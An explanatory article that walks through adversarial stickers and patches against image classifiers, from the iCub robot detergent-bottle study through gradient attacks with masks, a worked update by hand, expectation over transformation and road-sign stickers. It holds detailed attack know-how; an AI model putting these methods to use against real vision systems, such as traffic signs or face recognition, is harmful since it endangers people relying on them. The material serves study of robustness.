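# Adversarial stickers: how changing one region of an object can fool a robot's image classifier

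## How a robot recognises an object and how its classifier can be fooled

An adversarial sticker is a printed pattern that covers part of an object and causes an image classifier to report the wrong object. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cup" or "laundry detergent". To design the pattern, the attacker uses the classifier's own calculations to find which colours, in which places, make a wrong label more likely. A person looking at a detergent bottle with one of these stickers still sees a detergent bottle, with an odd-looking sticker on it.

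Researchers first studied such attacks on image files. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, applied them to the iCub, a humanoid research robot. In one attack, they simulated a sticker by altering only the label of a detergent bottle in an image, but they never printed one. We start with the iCub because its recognition system is simple enough to follow from the camera to the classification.

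### From the camera to a label

Teaching the iCub robot an object takes about twenty seconds. A person stands in front of the robot, says the object's name and turns the object around while the camera runs. The software described in *Teaching iCub to recognize objects using deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015) follows whatever is moving in front of the robot and cuts out the part of the picture around it. A longer report on the same system, *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets* (Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015), gives the camera frame as 320 by 240 pixels and the average crop as about 120 by 120, less than a fifth of the frame's area.

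Cropping made the classifier considerably more accurate, because the background was misleading it even without an attacker. The system labelled 50.6% of test images correctly when trained and tested on whole frames, 73.9% with the small crops, and 81.7% with objects marked out by hand.

In the version that Melis and colleagues attacked, the crop is a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 49,152 numbers. These go into a deep neural network, a chain of layers that each multiply their inputs by stored weights, add up the results and pass them on. The iCub's network learned its weights beforehand from ImageNet, a very large public collection of labelled photographs. The robot uses 4,096 numbers from a late layer, called deep features, rather than the network's final output, which would be one of ImageNet's categories. Two pictures of the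 same cup should give similar features even if the cup has turned, and a picture of a soap bottle should give different ones.

The last stage is much simpler. The robot has one linear classifier for each object it has learned. The classifier multiplies each feature by a separate weight, adds up the results and adds a constant to get that object's score. Suppose there were only two features, with values 1 and 2, and no constants. A cup classifier with weights 1 and −1 would give a score of 1 − 2 = −1, and a detergent classifier with weights −0.5 and 2 would give −0.5 + 4 = 3.5. The robot reports the object with the highest score, in this case detergent. A score is not a probability, and under this rule the robot always reports some object, even when every score is low.

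The robot then asks its human teacher whether the label is right. If the label is wrong, the teacher gives the correct one and the software adjusts the last stage, adding a linear classifier if the object is new.

Only the last stage, a linear classifier, changes as the robot learns new objects. *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition*, from IIT (the Italian institute that houses the iCub Facility), explains that, unlike a system that sorts pictures on the web, a robot has fairly few objects to tell apart, but nobody knows beforehand which ones, and it has to learn them from limited examples. One session yields 220 training pictures per object. Training a deep network from scratch takes far more pictures, and more computing power than the robot carries, whereas a linear classifier can be updated as new examples arrive. But this arrangement makes the robot less secure. If an altered picture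 of a detergent bottle produces the same features as a picture of a cup, Melis and colleagues point out, no adjustment of the last stage can separate the two, and someone would have to retrain the underlying network.

When nobody attacked it, the system labelled 70.3% of test images correctly across 28 objects, after training on images from all four days of recording. Pasquale and colleagues also asked how many objects the robot could tell apart with 98% accuracy. They could be 98% confident of reaching that accuracy with at most two randomly chosen objects.

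Voting over several frames makes a classifier more accurate. Pasquale and colleagues calculate in their longer report that a classifier that is right 70% of the time per frame would be right 78% of the time over three frames and 97% over 21, if the errors in different frames were independent. They aren't, so the real gain is smaller. Voting corrects errors that appear in only a few frames, but it would not correct the error caused by a sticker that fools the classifier in nearly every frame.

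### Adversarial examples

The iCub's feature extractor, a network called CaffeNet, follows the design of an earlier network, AlexNet, which researchers knew by 2013 was easy to fool. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, changed photographs by amounts too small to notice and got AlexNet to label a series of them "ostrich". They named such pictures adversarial examples. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one quick calculation per image was often enough. Both groups altered image files, which an attacker facing a robot's camera usually cannot do. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, instead used a physical object, patterned eyeglass frames, to fool face recognition. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to starting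 the history of these attacks with deep networks, because by 2004 researchers had already tricked linear spam filters with a few well-chosen changes to the wording of an email.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Many definitions add that it must still look normal to a person. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires it to resemble a valid input. A sticker meets that condition only loosely, since anyone can see it, but a person would still name the object correctly.

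Adding random noise to a picture is a poor way to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still identified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of other digit classifiers to zero. An attacker needs to change the pixels in the right direction, which can be calculated from the gradient.

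The gradient is a list with one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which a score changes as that value rises. For example, if a score is 3*a* − 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are pixel values, its gradient is (3, −2). Raising *a* by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, and raising *b* by 0.1 subtracts 0.2, so an attacker who wants a higher score brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients when training deep networks, also works for attacks. The attacker uses it to change the picture while keeping the network's weights fixed, instead of adjusting the weights as training does.

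Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why tiny changes are enough. In a purely linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, shifting every input by ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by ε × *m* × *n*. For such a model with the iCub's 49,152 inputs, and with ε and *m* both 0.01, the score rises by about 4.9, although no input moves by more than 0.01. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after the attack, which used a much larger ε of 0.25.

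Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks can be fooled this way because they behave almost linearly near any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the original picture and its adversarial version fell into different linear pieces of the network's function, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This is strong evidence against the explanation, but it doesn't undermine the attack itself, which fooled one deep digit classifier on 89.4% of images.

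### Kinds of attack

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier give one chosen wrong label, such as "cup" for detergent, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. An untargeted attack is never harder, because an attacker can run a targeted attack for each wrong label and keep the one that needs the smallest change, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

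The names for these two kinds of attack vary between papers. Melis and colleagues use "error-specific" and "error-generic" because older security research already used "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or service. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), who work on faces, use "impersonation" and "dodging" in *Adversarial Generative Nets*.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can use a transfer attack, which computes the pattern on a substitute model that may also fool the real one. Szegedy and colleagues tested six digit classifiers and found that examples made for one caused errors in another 2% to 87% of the time, depending on the pair.

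Biggio and Roli add a gray-box category between white-box and black-box, and argue that even a black-box attacker knows what task the system performs and roughly what data it learned from. In the iCub's case, for example, CaffeNet is available online, so an outsider would lack only the last stage and could train a substitute for that stage on photographs of similar objects.

### Measuring the size of a change

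To compare attacks, researchers measure how much each one changes a picture. Carlini and Wagner describe three common measures. The first is the number of pixels that changed. The second is the largest change to any single value. The third is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here are all three for a picture of four grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

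| Change | Pixels changed | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All four pixels by 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Whether an attack counts as small depends on how the change is measured. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred to measure the largest change to any pixel, because ordinary image files round away differences below 1/255 and a classifier should not react to them. A sticker is a huge change by that measure, but it can be modest when measured by the number of pixels altered. At the extreme, the attack in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) strongly altered a single pixel in small images, or around 50 in high-resolution ones. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three measures matches human perception perfectly.

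### Stickers and patches

An adversarial patch is an adversarial pattern confined to one area of the image. A sticker is a patch attached to part of the surface of the object the attacker wants misread. Other patches sit elsewhere in view, on a table or a wall. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, describes two attacks on road signs. One covered the real sign with a whole adversarial sign, which is not a sticker by this definition, and the other used stickers, attaching patterns to the real sign.

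The iCub crops its picture to the moving object before passing it to the network. A sticker on the object moves with it and so stays in the crop, while a patch lying on the table would mostly be cut out.

### The eyeglass frames

The eyeglass frames that Sharif and colleagues made in 2016 are the closest forerunner of the iCub sticker, and two of the face recognisers they attacked were built the same way as the iCub's system. For both, the researchers kept the first 37 layers of an existing face network unchanged and trained only a new final stage, on about 40 pictures per person. One recogniser could identify ten people and the other 143.

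The attack was white-box and could change only the colours of the frames, about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image. Starting from a solid colour, the program followed the gradient for up to 300 steps, shifting and tilting the frames slightly at each step so that the pattern would tolerate small movements. It worked on a set of photographs of the wearer at once, and it penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that the printer could not reproduce. Concentrating the change in the frames was useful because changes spread over the entire face would have been lost in printing errors. When the attack could alter the entire face, the average change per pixel was 1.7 on a scale of 255, while printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9.

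A printed pair of frames cost about $0.22. Three of the researchers wore them for 30 to 50 photographs per session, and the success rate is the share of photographs in which the recogniser made the intended mistake. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of each wearer's photographs. The 80% came from a man whose first frames had failed in every photograph, but who then succeeded with frames covering 10% of the image. He was the only glasses-wearer among the people this recogniser was trained to identify, and the researchers suspected that wearing any glasses made it more likely to identify him.

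Impersonation results varied more. Four of the six attempts succeeded in 88% to 100% of photographs, and the other two in about 16%. When the recogniser rejected matches below a confidence threshold, the success rates of the two weak attempts fell to zero, and that of one strong attempt fell from 88% to 48%.

These conditions made the attack easier, because the room had no exterior windows, the distance was fixed and the wearer kept a neutral expression. The group also tried a black-box version against Face++, a commercial service that returned only its three best guesses and their confidence scores. All four attempted impersonations succeeded, each taking between 25 and 134 queries on average, but the glasses were drawn into the image file and never worn.

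## Computing a false label with changes to one region only

Sharif and colleagues let their program change only the colours inside a pair of eyeglass frames. Melis and colleagues built a similar search for the iCub. The attacker chooses a quantity to increase or decrease and sets limits on how the picture may change. A short program then changes the picture in small steps within those limits. Depending on the limits, the result is either a faint change to the whole picture or a strong change to one part of it, like a sticker. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has the weights of CaffeNet and of the linear classifiers that the robot has learned.

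### The score difference

The robot reports whichever object has the highest score. An attacker who wants a detergent bottle to pass for a cup could try simply to raise the cup score, but the same change might raise the detergent score even more. Melis and colleagues therefore work with the difference between two scores, which they write as Ω:

Ω(*x*) = *f*ₖ(*x*) − max *f*ₗ(*x*), over all objects *l* other than *k*

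Here *x* is the picture, *f*ₖ(*x*) is the score of a chosen object *k*, and the second term is the highest score among the other objects. Suppose a picture of a detergent bottle scores 3.5 for detergent, 2 for sponge and −1 for cup. Then Ω is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5 for detergent and −1 − 3.5 = −4.5 for cup. The robot reports the chosen object when its Ω is above zero.

In a targeted attack, *k* is the object the attacker wants the robot to report, and the program maximises Ω. In an untargeted attack, *k* is the true object, and the program minimises Ω. In the example, an untargeted attack would start by pushing the picture towards sponge, which is only 1.5 behind, whereas a targeted attack aimed at cup would have to close a gap of 4.5. Biggio and Roli flip signs in their survey to make both versions maximisations, but the attack is the same.

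### Limits on the picture

Without limits, the program could replace the bottle with a picture of a cup. Melis and colleagues set two limits. One, called *d*max, caps the total change, measured as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pictures. Pixel values run from 0 to 255. A *d*max of 250 allows a change of about 1.1 to each of the picture's 49,152 values, which nobody would notice, or a change of 250 to a single value, which takes it from black almost to white.

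The other limit is a lower and an upper bound on each value. Normally these are 0 and 255, the range an image file can hold. To make a sticker, the attacker sets both bounds to the original value for every pixel outside the chosen region. If the red value of a pixel on the bottle's cap is 87 and both its bounds are 87, the program has to leave it at 87. Pixels on the label keep their bounds of 0 and 255, so the program can change them freely. The bounds act as a mask, a map of which pixels the attack may change.

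An attacker can also limit the sum of the absolute changes instead of the Euclidean distance, which concentrates the attack on a few pixels. Demontis (2018), a doctoral thesis by one of the iCub study's co-authors titled *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, compares the two limits on a handwritten 9 altered so that a classifier labels it an 8. The Euclidean limit produced a faint blur, and the limit on the sum produced scattered specks that people spot more easily. But the specks fall wherever the classifier is most sensitive, including the background, so an attacker still needs the mask to keep the changes within an area that one printed sticker can cover.

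### The program, line by line

The program itself has five lines:

1. Copy the original picture into *x*′, the working copy.
2. Start a loop.
3. Store the working copy as *x*, compute the gradient of Ω at *x*, and set *x*′ = Π(*x* + *r* × *η* × gradient).
4. Leave the loop if Ω has changed by no more than a small threshold since the last round. Otherwise repeat line 3.
5. Return *x*′.

Line 3 is the main step. In it, the number *r* is +1 for a targeted attack, which moves up the gradient, and −1 for an untargeted attack, which moves down it. The step size *η* sets how much the picture changes in each round.

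The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the picture back within the limits after each step. The program first clips each pixel value to its bounds, so a value of 270 becomes 255 and a frozen value returns to its original. If the total change is still longer than *d*max, the program can then shrink all the changes by the same factor until the length is within the limit. Shrinking never breaks the pixel bounds, because it moves every value towards the original picture, which satisfies them.

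The stopping rule in line 4 does not depend on the label. A program looking for the smallest successful change, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would stop as soon as the robot reported "cup". This program continues until Ω stops improving, so it tends to use the whole allowance and end with a confident error. Biggio and Roli defend this choice, arguing that a real attacker has no reason to stop at the boundary, though they still think minimal changes are useful for measuring how sensitive a classifier is. The program can also fail if Ω levels off while the robot still reports "detergent".

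Computing the gradient takes two stages, because the pixels affect the scores only through the 4,096 deep features. The chain rule multiplies the rates of change along the way:

gradient of *f*ᵢ = (change in score *i* per feature) × (change in features per pixel value)

For a linear classifier, the first factor is its list of weights. The second is a table with 4,096 rows and 49,152 columns, or about 201 million entries. Backpropagation doesn't need to build this table. It takes the difference between the weights for the chosen object and those for the highest-scoring other object, and passes it backwards through the network to get one number per pixel value. The highest-scoring other object can change between rounds, so the program has to check the scores again in each round.

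The method needs a last stage with a usable gradient. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, has no usable gradient because its output stays constant and then jumps. Melis and colleagues suggest that the attacker train a smooth substitute for such a classifier and compute the gradient on that.

### One update by hand

Here is a targeted attack on a picture with only three grey pixels, with values 40, 160 and 30. The third is the bottle's label, and the attacker freezes the other two. A very simple network computes two features from the pixels:

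- feature 1 = 0.01 × pixel 1 + 0.02 × pixel 3 = 1
- feature 2 = 0.02 × pixel 2 − 0.04 × pixel 3 = 2

The cup classifier has weights 1 and −1, and the detergent classifier has weights −0.5 and 2. The scores are −1 for cup and 3.5 for detergent, so the robot reports detergent. Ω for cup is −4.5.

Subtracting the detergent weights from the cup weights gives 1.5 and −3. These are the rates at which Ω changes with the two features. The chain rule turns them into rates for the pixels:

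- pixel 1: 1.5 × 0.01 = 0.015
- pixel 2: −3 × 0.02 = −0.06
- pixel 3: 1.5 × 0.02 + (−3) × (−0.04) = 0.15

With a step size of 160, the program adds 2.4, −9.6 and 24 to the three pixels, which gives 42.4, 150.4 and 54. Projection then returns the first two pixels, which are frozen, to 40 and 160, so the picture is now 40, 160 and 54. Ω has risen to −0.9, but the robot still reports detergent after this one update.

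Suppose *d*max is 40. The next update would raise the third pixel to 78, which is 48 above its original value, so projection lowers it to 70.

| Round | Pixel 3 | Total change | Cup score | Detergent score | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 0 | −1 | 3.5 | −4.5 |
| 1 | 54 | 24 | 0.44 | 1.34 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 70 | 40 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 1.4 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The robot reports "cup" from round 2 onwards, and the program stops after round 3 because Ω no longer changes. The gradient is the same in every round in this toy network, but in a real one it shifts as the picture changes, so the program recomputes it and takes small steps.

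In this example, freezing all but one pixel only slightly increases the size of the change the attacker needs. Demontis shows that a change of a given Euclidean length can move a linear classifier's score by at most that length times the Euclidean length of the weights. The three rates above have a Euclidean length of about 0.162, so an attacker who could alter the whole picture would need a change of 4.5 / 0.162, or about 27.7, to bring cup level with detergent. An attacker who could alter only the third pixel would need a change of 4.5 / 0.15 = 30.

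Whether a sticker can work depends on the region, though. If the attacker could change only the first pixel, they would need to raise it by 300. It can rise by only 215 before it reaches the maximum of 255, so no sticker there could work, however large the limit on total change.

### Accuracy under attack

Melis and colleagues tested the attack on iCubWorld28, a set of pictures that Pasquale and colleagues recorded with the robot. It has 28 objects, four of each of seven kinds: cups, plates, soaps, sponges, sprayers, dishwashing detergents and laundry detergents. Since the robot has trouble telling one cup from another even without an attacker, they also used a smaller set, iCubWorld7, with one object of each kind. An untargeted attack is harder on the smaller set because it has to make the robot mistake one kind of object for another. With all 28 objects, getting the robot to mistake one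 cup for another is enough.

The tests used the first 100 pictures of each object, 2,800 in the larger set and 700 in the smaller. There are fewer independent tests than pictures. Pasquale and colleagues kept one frame about every 0.09 seconds, so 100 consecutive pictures cover roughly nine seconds of somebody turning an object in front of the camera.

The study compared two undefended classifiers for the last stage. The first was a linear support vector machine (SVM), trained to leave the widest possible gap between one object's pictures and the rest. Without an attack, it performed almost identically to the linear method in Pasquale and colleagues' original tests. The second was an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a picture by how close its features are to those of stored training pictures, so the boundary between two objects can curve.

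For each classifier, Melis and colleagues plotted accuracy against the limit *d*max, from 0 to 250, under both targeted and untargeted attacks. In the targeted tests, they chose a different target object in each repetition and averaged the results. As the limit grew, accuracy fell at a similar rate for the linear and RBF classifiers. They show these results only as curves, without exact figures. A third version, which does not label pictures unlike its training examples, lost accuracy more slowly in most tests.

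The RBF result is evidence against an older hope that a curved boundary would protect a classifier. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study of a detector for malicious PDF files, in which the researchers' most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past an RBF classifier. The researchers credited the curved boundary, but they had in effect designed their attack for linear classifiers. They later broke similar detectors by following the gradient. On the iCub, both classifiers also use the same deep features, so an attack that distorts those features harms both.

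The curves show how often the robot still gives the right label, which differs from the success rate of a targeted attack. Accuracy drops even if the attacker aims for "cup" and the robot answers "sponge". Errors that the robot would have made without the attack also lower accuracy. The share of pictures given the attacker's chosen label could therefore be well below the share that the robot got wrong.

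### The detergent bottle

The sticker appears in a single illustration. Melis and colleagues took one picture of a laundry detergent bottle, the third of four in the collection, and tried to make the robot label it "cup3", one particular cup. They first let the program alter every pixel. With a limit of 100, the robot still classified the picture as detergent, and with limits of 250 and 500 it classified it as the cup. According to Biggio and Roli, changes in these pictures start to become visible, though barely, at around 150 to 200.

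The smallest successful change found had a length of 290.03 when every pixel could change, and 2,225.88, about 7.7 times as much, when only the bottle's label could. The 290.03 can't be the true minimum, because the picture with a limit of 250 was already classified as a cup. A search that follows the gradient doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much larger the change must be when it is restricted to the label.

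In a picture of 128 by 128 pixels, the size the study gives, a change of 290 spread evenly over all 49,152 values comes to about 1.3 levels out of 255 for each value. Melis and colleagues don't give the size of the label, but if it filled a tenth of the picture, a change of 2,226 would come to about 32 levels for each value inside it. The axes around the study's illustrations run past 200, so the pictures may be larger, which would make both averages lower. Either way, as Melis and colleagues say, the altered label is easier for a person to notice than the faint change to the whole picture.

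The example shows that changing only the area of the bottle's label can make this classifier identify this picture of detergent as a cup. Melis and colleagues don't report how often attacks on one region succeed, whether on other pictures of the same bottle, on other objects or with other target labels. The accuracy curves don't measure this either, since they come from attacks on the whole picture and only cover changes up to a limit of 250, about a ninth of what the simulated sticker needed.

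The program also fitted the pattern to only one of the many pictures the robot sees. When somebody turns the bottle by a few degrees, the label lands on different pixels, at a different angle and perhaps in different light. The attack includes nothing that would keep the pattern working after such a change. The study does not test whether the robot would still report a cup if the pattern were pasted onto the label in the next few frames of the same recording, though this would be simple to do.

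### The unprinted sticker

Melis and colleagues write that an attacker could make a real adversarial object by "simply attaching" the sticker to the bottle, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that they built no such object. They argue that this omission matters little, because earlier work had found the distortions from printing and photographing a picture to be "irrelevant", and because the eyeglass frames had already fooled face recognition. Demontis's thesis, which repeats the study the following year, doesn't add a printed version either.

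In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered photographs to fool Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, printed them on an office printer and photographed the printouts with a phone. Among the altered pictures that fooled the classifier as files, they measured the share that it labelled correctly in the phone photographs, which they called the destruction rate. Each test used 102 randomly chosen pictures. They repeated the tests with pictures chosen because the classifier labelled the original correctly and was at least 80% confident in its wrong label for the altered file. The results below are for changes of at most 16 levels to any pixel value.

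| Attack | Destruction rate, random pictures | Destruction rate, chosen pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One step, any wrong label | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Many small steps, any wrong label | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many small steps, one chosen wrong label | 72.2% | 87.5% |

"Irrelevant" describes at most the top row. The attack on the detergent bottle took many small steps towards one chosen label, so it most resembles the attack in the bottom row, where printing and photographing undid most of the attacks. Even those rates may make a targeted attack look more successful than it is, because a picture counts as surviving if the classifier gives it any wrong label, including one that the attacker didn't want.

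The table also shows that, for the attacks with many steps, the confidently wrong pictures fared worse, although one would expect a picture well past the boundary to tolerate more distortion than one that has only just crossed it. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that such attacks reach high confidence through finely matched pixel values, which the printer and camera disturb. The iCub program also takes many steps and keeps raising the classifier's confidence after the label has changed, so its patterns could be fragile in the same way.

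However, a sticker can use much stronger colours, and Kurakin and colleagues found that larger changes survived better. For the one-step attack on random pictures, the destruction rate was 46.7% when they allowed changes of up to 4 levels per value and 12.5% when they allowed up to 16. A label altered by about 30 levels might do better still. Kurakin and colleagues also did not prepare their pictures for the printer, and they expected attacks that accounted for the camera to succeed more often.

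The eyeglass frames support that expectation, but they are weak evidence for the iCub pattern itself, because Melis and colleagues' program takes none of the steps that helped the frames work after printing and despite small movements. The frames show that somebody could probably design a working sticker for the bottle with a better program.

Kurakin and colleagues also worked in easier conditions than a robot would face. They photographed flat sheets from roughly straight ahead in normal indoor light, and software used codes printed in the corners to straighten and crop each picture exactly. A bottle in somebody's hand is curved, and its distance and angle change from one frame to the next. A month before the iCub study appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that distance alone can weaken a pattern that wasn't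 designed to work at different distances. A detector found their altered stop signs 45% as often as unaltered ones from half a metre, and 96% as often from a metre and a half.

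## Printing a sticker that works on a real object

A sticker for a real bottle must still fool the classifier after it has been printed, even when somebody turns the bottle, brings it closer to the camera or switches on a lamp.

*AdvScene* (2026), a paper on testing patches in varied scenes, lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing faults and sensor noise among the difficulties of making a patch work on a real object. A flat label turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, and at twice the distance it fills a quarter as many pixels. The label on a bottle is curved, so its edges turn away from the camera even when its middle faces the lens.

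Distance also destroys fine detail. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) describes patterns for vehicle roofs, designed to fool a camera looking down from the air. Each pattern had 256 by 256 dots on a square two metres wide. At the planned height, each camera pixel covered a square 5.6 centimetres wide, so about 51 dots merged into one pixel and any contrast between them was lost.

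Printers cannot reproduce every colour a program can specify. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the prints about 46% less colourful than requested. The room's lighting and the camera then shift the colours again. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which differences between cameras' image processing strongly affected whether an attack kept working.

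In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe two more obstacles. A change can be too faint for the camera to register. Attacks on whole pictures also alter the background, which an attacker cannot print on and which changes whenever the object moves. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a survey of 94 attacks, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) say difficulties like these are why most researchers still work on image files.

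### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with these changes by simulating them while they computed the pattern. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for a pattern that does well on average over many randomly altered views. The program maximises the average, over transformations *t*, of

log P(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − *λ* × *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*))

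Here *x* is the original picture and *x*′ is the altered one. A transformation *t* might rotate the picture by ten degrees and darken it a little. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to *y*, the label the attacker chose. The distance *d* measures how different the two pictures look after the transformation, using a colour space where distances roughly match what people perceive. The weight *λ* sets how much that difference counts against the pattern.

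In each round, the program draws new random transformations, applies them to the current pattern, computes a gradient for each view and moves the pattern a step along the average gradient. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the log-probability by 0.3 when the bottle faces the camera but lowers it by 0.2 when the bottle is turned, while brightening a second pixel raises it by 0.1 in both views. The average changes are 0.05 and 0.1, so this method favours the second pixel, whereas an attack on the front view alone would favour the first.

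The logarithm heavily penalizes views in which the sticker fails, which suits an attacker who wants it to work from every viewpoint. A pattern that gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in nine views and 0.001 in a tenth has an average log probability of −0.70. A pattern that gives it 0.6 in all ten views scores better, at −0.51, although its average probability is much lower.

To compute the gradient, the program has to work backwards through both the classifier and the transformation. This is easy for a flat picture. For a solid object in a fixed pose and light, each pixel of a simple computer rendering is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues modified a renderer to output those weights. Because rendering new poses takes time, they reused up to 32 old views in each batch of 40.

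The attacker also has to decide how much variation to simulate. For objects that they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues drew each property at random from these ranges, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | any |
| Camera distance, in the renderer's units | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Brightness, multiplied by | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Brightness, shifted by | −0.15 to 0.15 |
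| Each colour channel, multiplied by | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Each colour channel, shifted by | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Camera noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 |

They also varied the background colour and the object's position slightly. The two rows for colour channels represent the printer's effect on colour. Sharif and colleagues had dealt with printing by mapping the colours they asked for to the colours that came out, but Athalye and colleagues found that their 3D printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so no fixed map would have been accurate. The farthest view is only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, a much smaller change in distance than when somebody holds a bottle out to a robot.

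Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had fooled with flat printouts. In simulation, they made 200 patterns for ten solid objects and tested each in 100 random poses. On average, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 83.4% of views. They then printed two objects and photographed each 100 times while walking around it and moving it up and down. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

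The turtle fooled the classifier from many sides and in very different light, which resolves the main doubt left by the flat printouts. But the pattern covered the whole turtle, and a sticker gives an attacker far less surface to change.

Athalye and colleagues also warn that their method isn't guaranteed to work for views outside the simulated range, and that a wider range generally needs a stronger pattern. Covering more conditions also made decals less effective in simulations by Shrestha and colleagues. When they computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 aerial images, all 24 decals hid the vehicle from a program that labels every pixel. A single decal computed to work on every vehicle, height and placement hid the vehicle in only 10 of the 24 images. Part of that drop comes from having to suit different vehicles, which a sticker made for one bottle doesn't have to do.

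### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt and colleagues worked on real road signs, most of them stop signs, and stuck their patterns onto the object itself. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, minimises a sum of three terms:

*λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ + NPS + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M* · *δ*)), *y*\*)

The pattern is *δ*, and *M* is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones. Multiplying *δ* by *M* sets the pattern to zero everywhere outside the sticker, which has the same effect as the frozen pixels in the iCub program. The attacker can also shape the mask like something people expect to see on a sign, such as graffiti.

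The first term penalizes the size of the change. The double bars denote a measure of that size, such as Euclidean length, and *λ* is a weight that the attacker chooses. The iCub program sets a fixed limit on the total change, whereas here the pattern can always be made stronger, but this is worthwhile only if it lowers the other terms by more than it raises the penalty. Eykholt and colleagues raised *λ* when they wanted a fainter pattern on a right-turn sign.

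Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score (NPS) for the eyeglass frames. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together its distances from all the colours the printer can make, then adds up the products. If a printer could make only the greys 0, 0.5 and 1, a grey of 0.7 would score 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.042, and a grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0 × 0.5 = 0. A colour scores zero if it matches any printable colour, so the penalty favours patterns whose colours will print as intended.

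The third term makes the sticker fool the classifier. *J* measures how far the classifier *f* is from giving the target label *y*\*, and the program averages it over many pictures *xᵢ* of the object. Some are real photographs of the sign at different distances and angles and in different light. The program makes others by randomly cropping these photographs, changing the brightness and distorting the shape.

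The alignment function *Tᵢ* puts the pattern in the right place in each picture. If the sign in picture *i* is tilted and small, *Tᵢ* tilts and shrinks the pattern to match. Without *Tᵢ*, the program would add the pattern to the same pixels in every picture, and in most of them the pattern would be in the wrong place.

Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs because they suspected that simulated changes alone miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues object that taking and preparing many photographs for each attack takes a lot of work, and that the method has no clear extension to solid objects, whose surfaces map to the picture in a more complicated way. Neither group ran both methods on the same object, so their results don't settle the argument. The objection about solid objects looks weaker after the coffee mug test described below, although the camera in that test moved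 only 15 degrees to the side.

### Choosing where the stickers go

The mask's position made a difference in early trials, so Eykholt and colleagues used the program to help choose it. They first computed a pattern with a mask that covered the entire sign, measuring the pattern's size by the sum of the absolute changes. As in Demontis's handwritten 9, that measure favours large changes in a few places. Those places showed which parts of the sign the classifier was most sensitive to.

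They then drew a new mask over those parts and recomputed the pattern from the start, this time with the Euclidean length as the size penalty. The second pattern fills its regions more evenly, which makes it easier to print and cut out. For the stop sign, this gave one design of black and white blocks that resemble abstract art and another that spelled out "LOVE" and "HATE" like graffiti.

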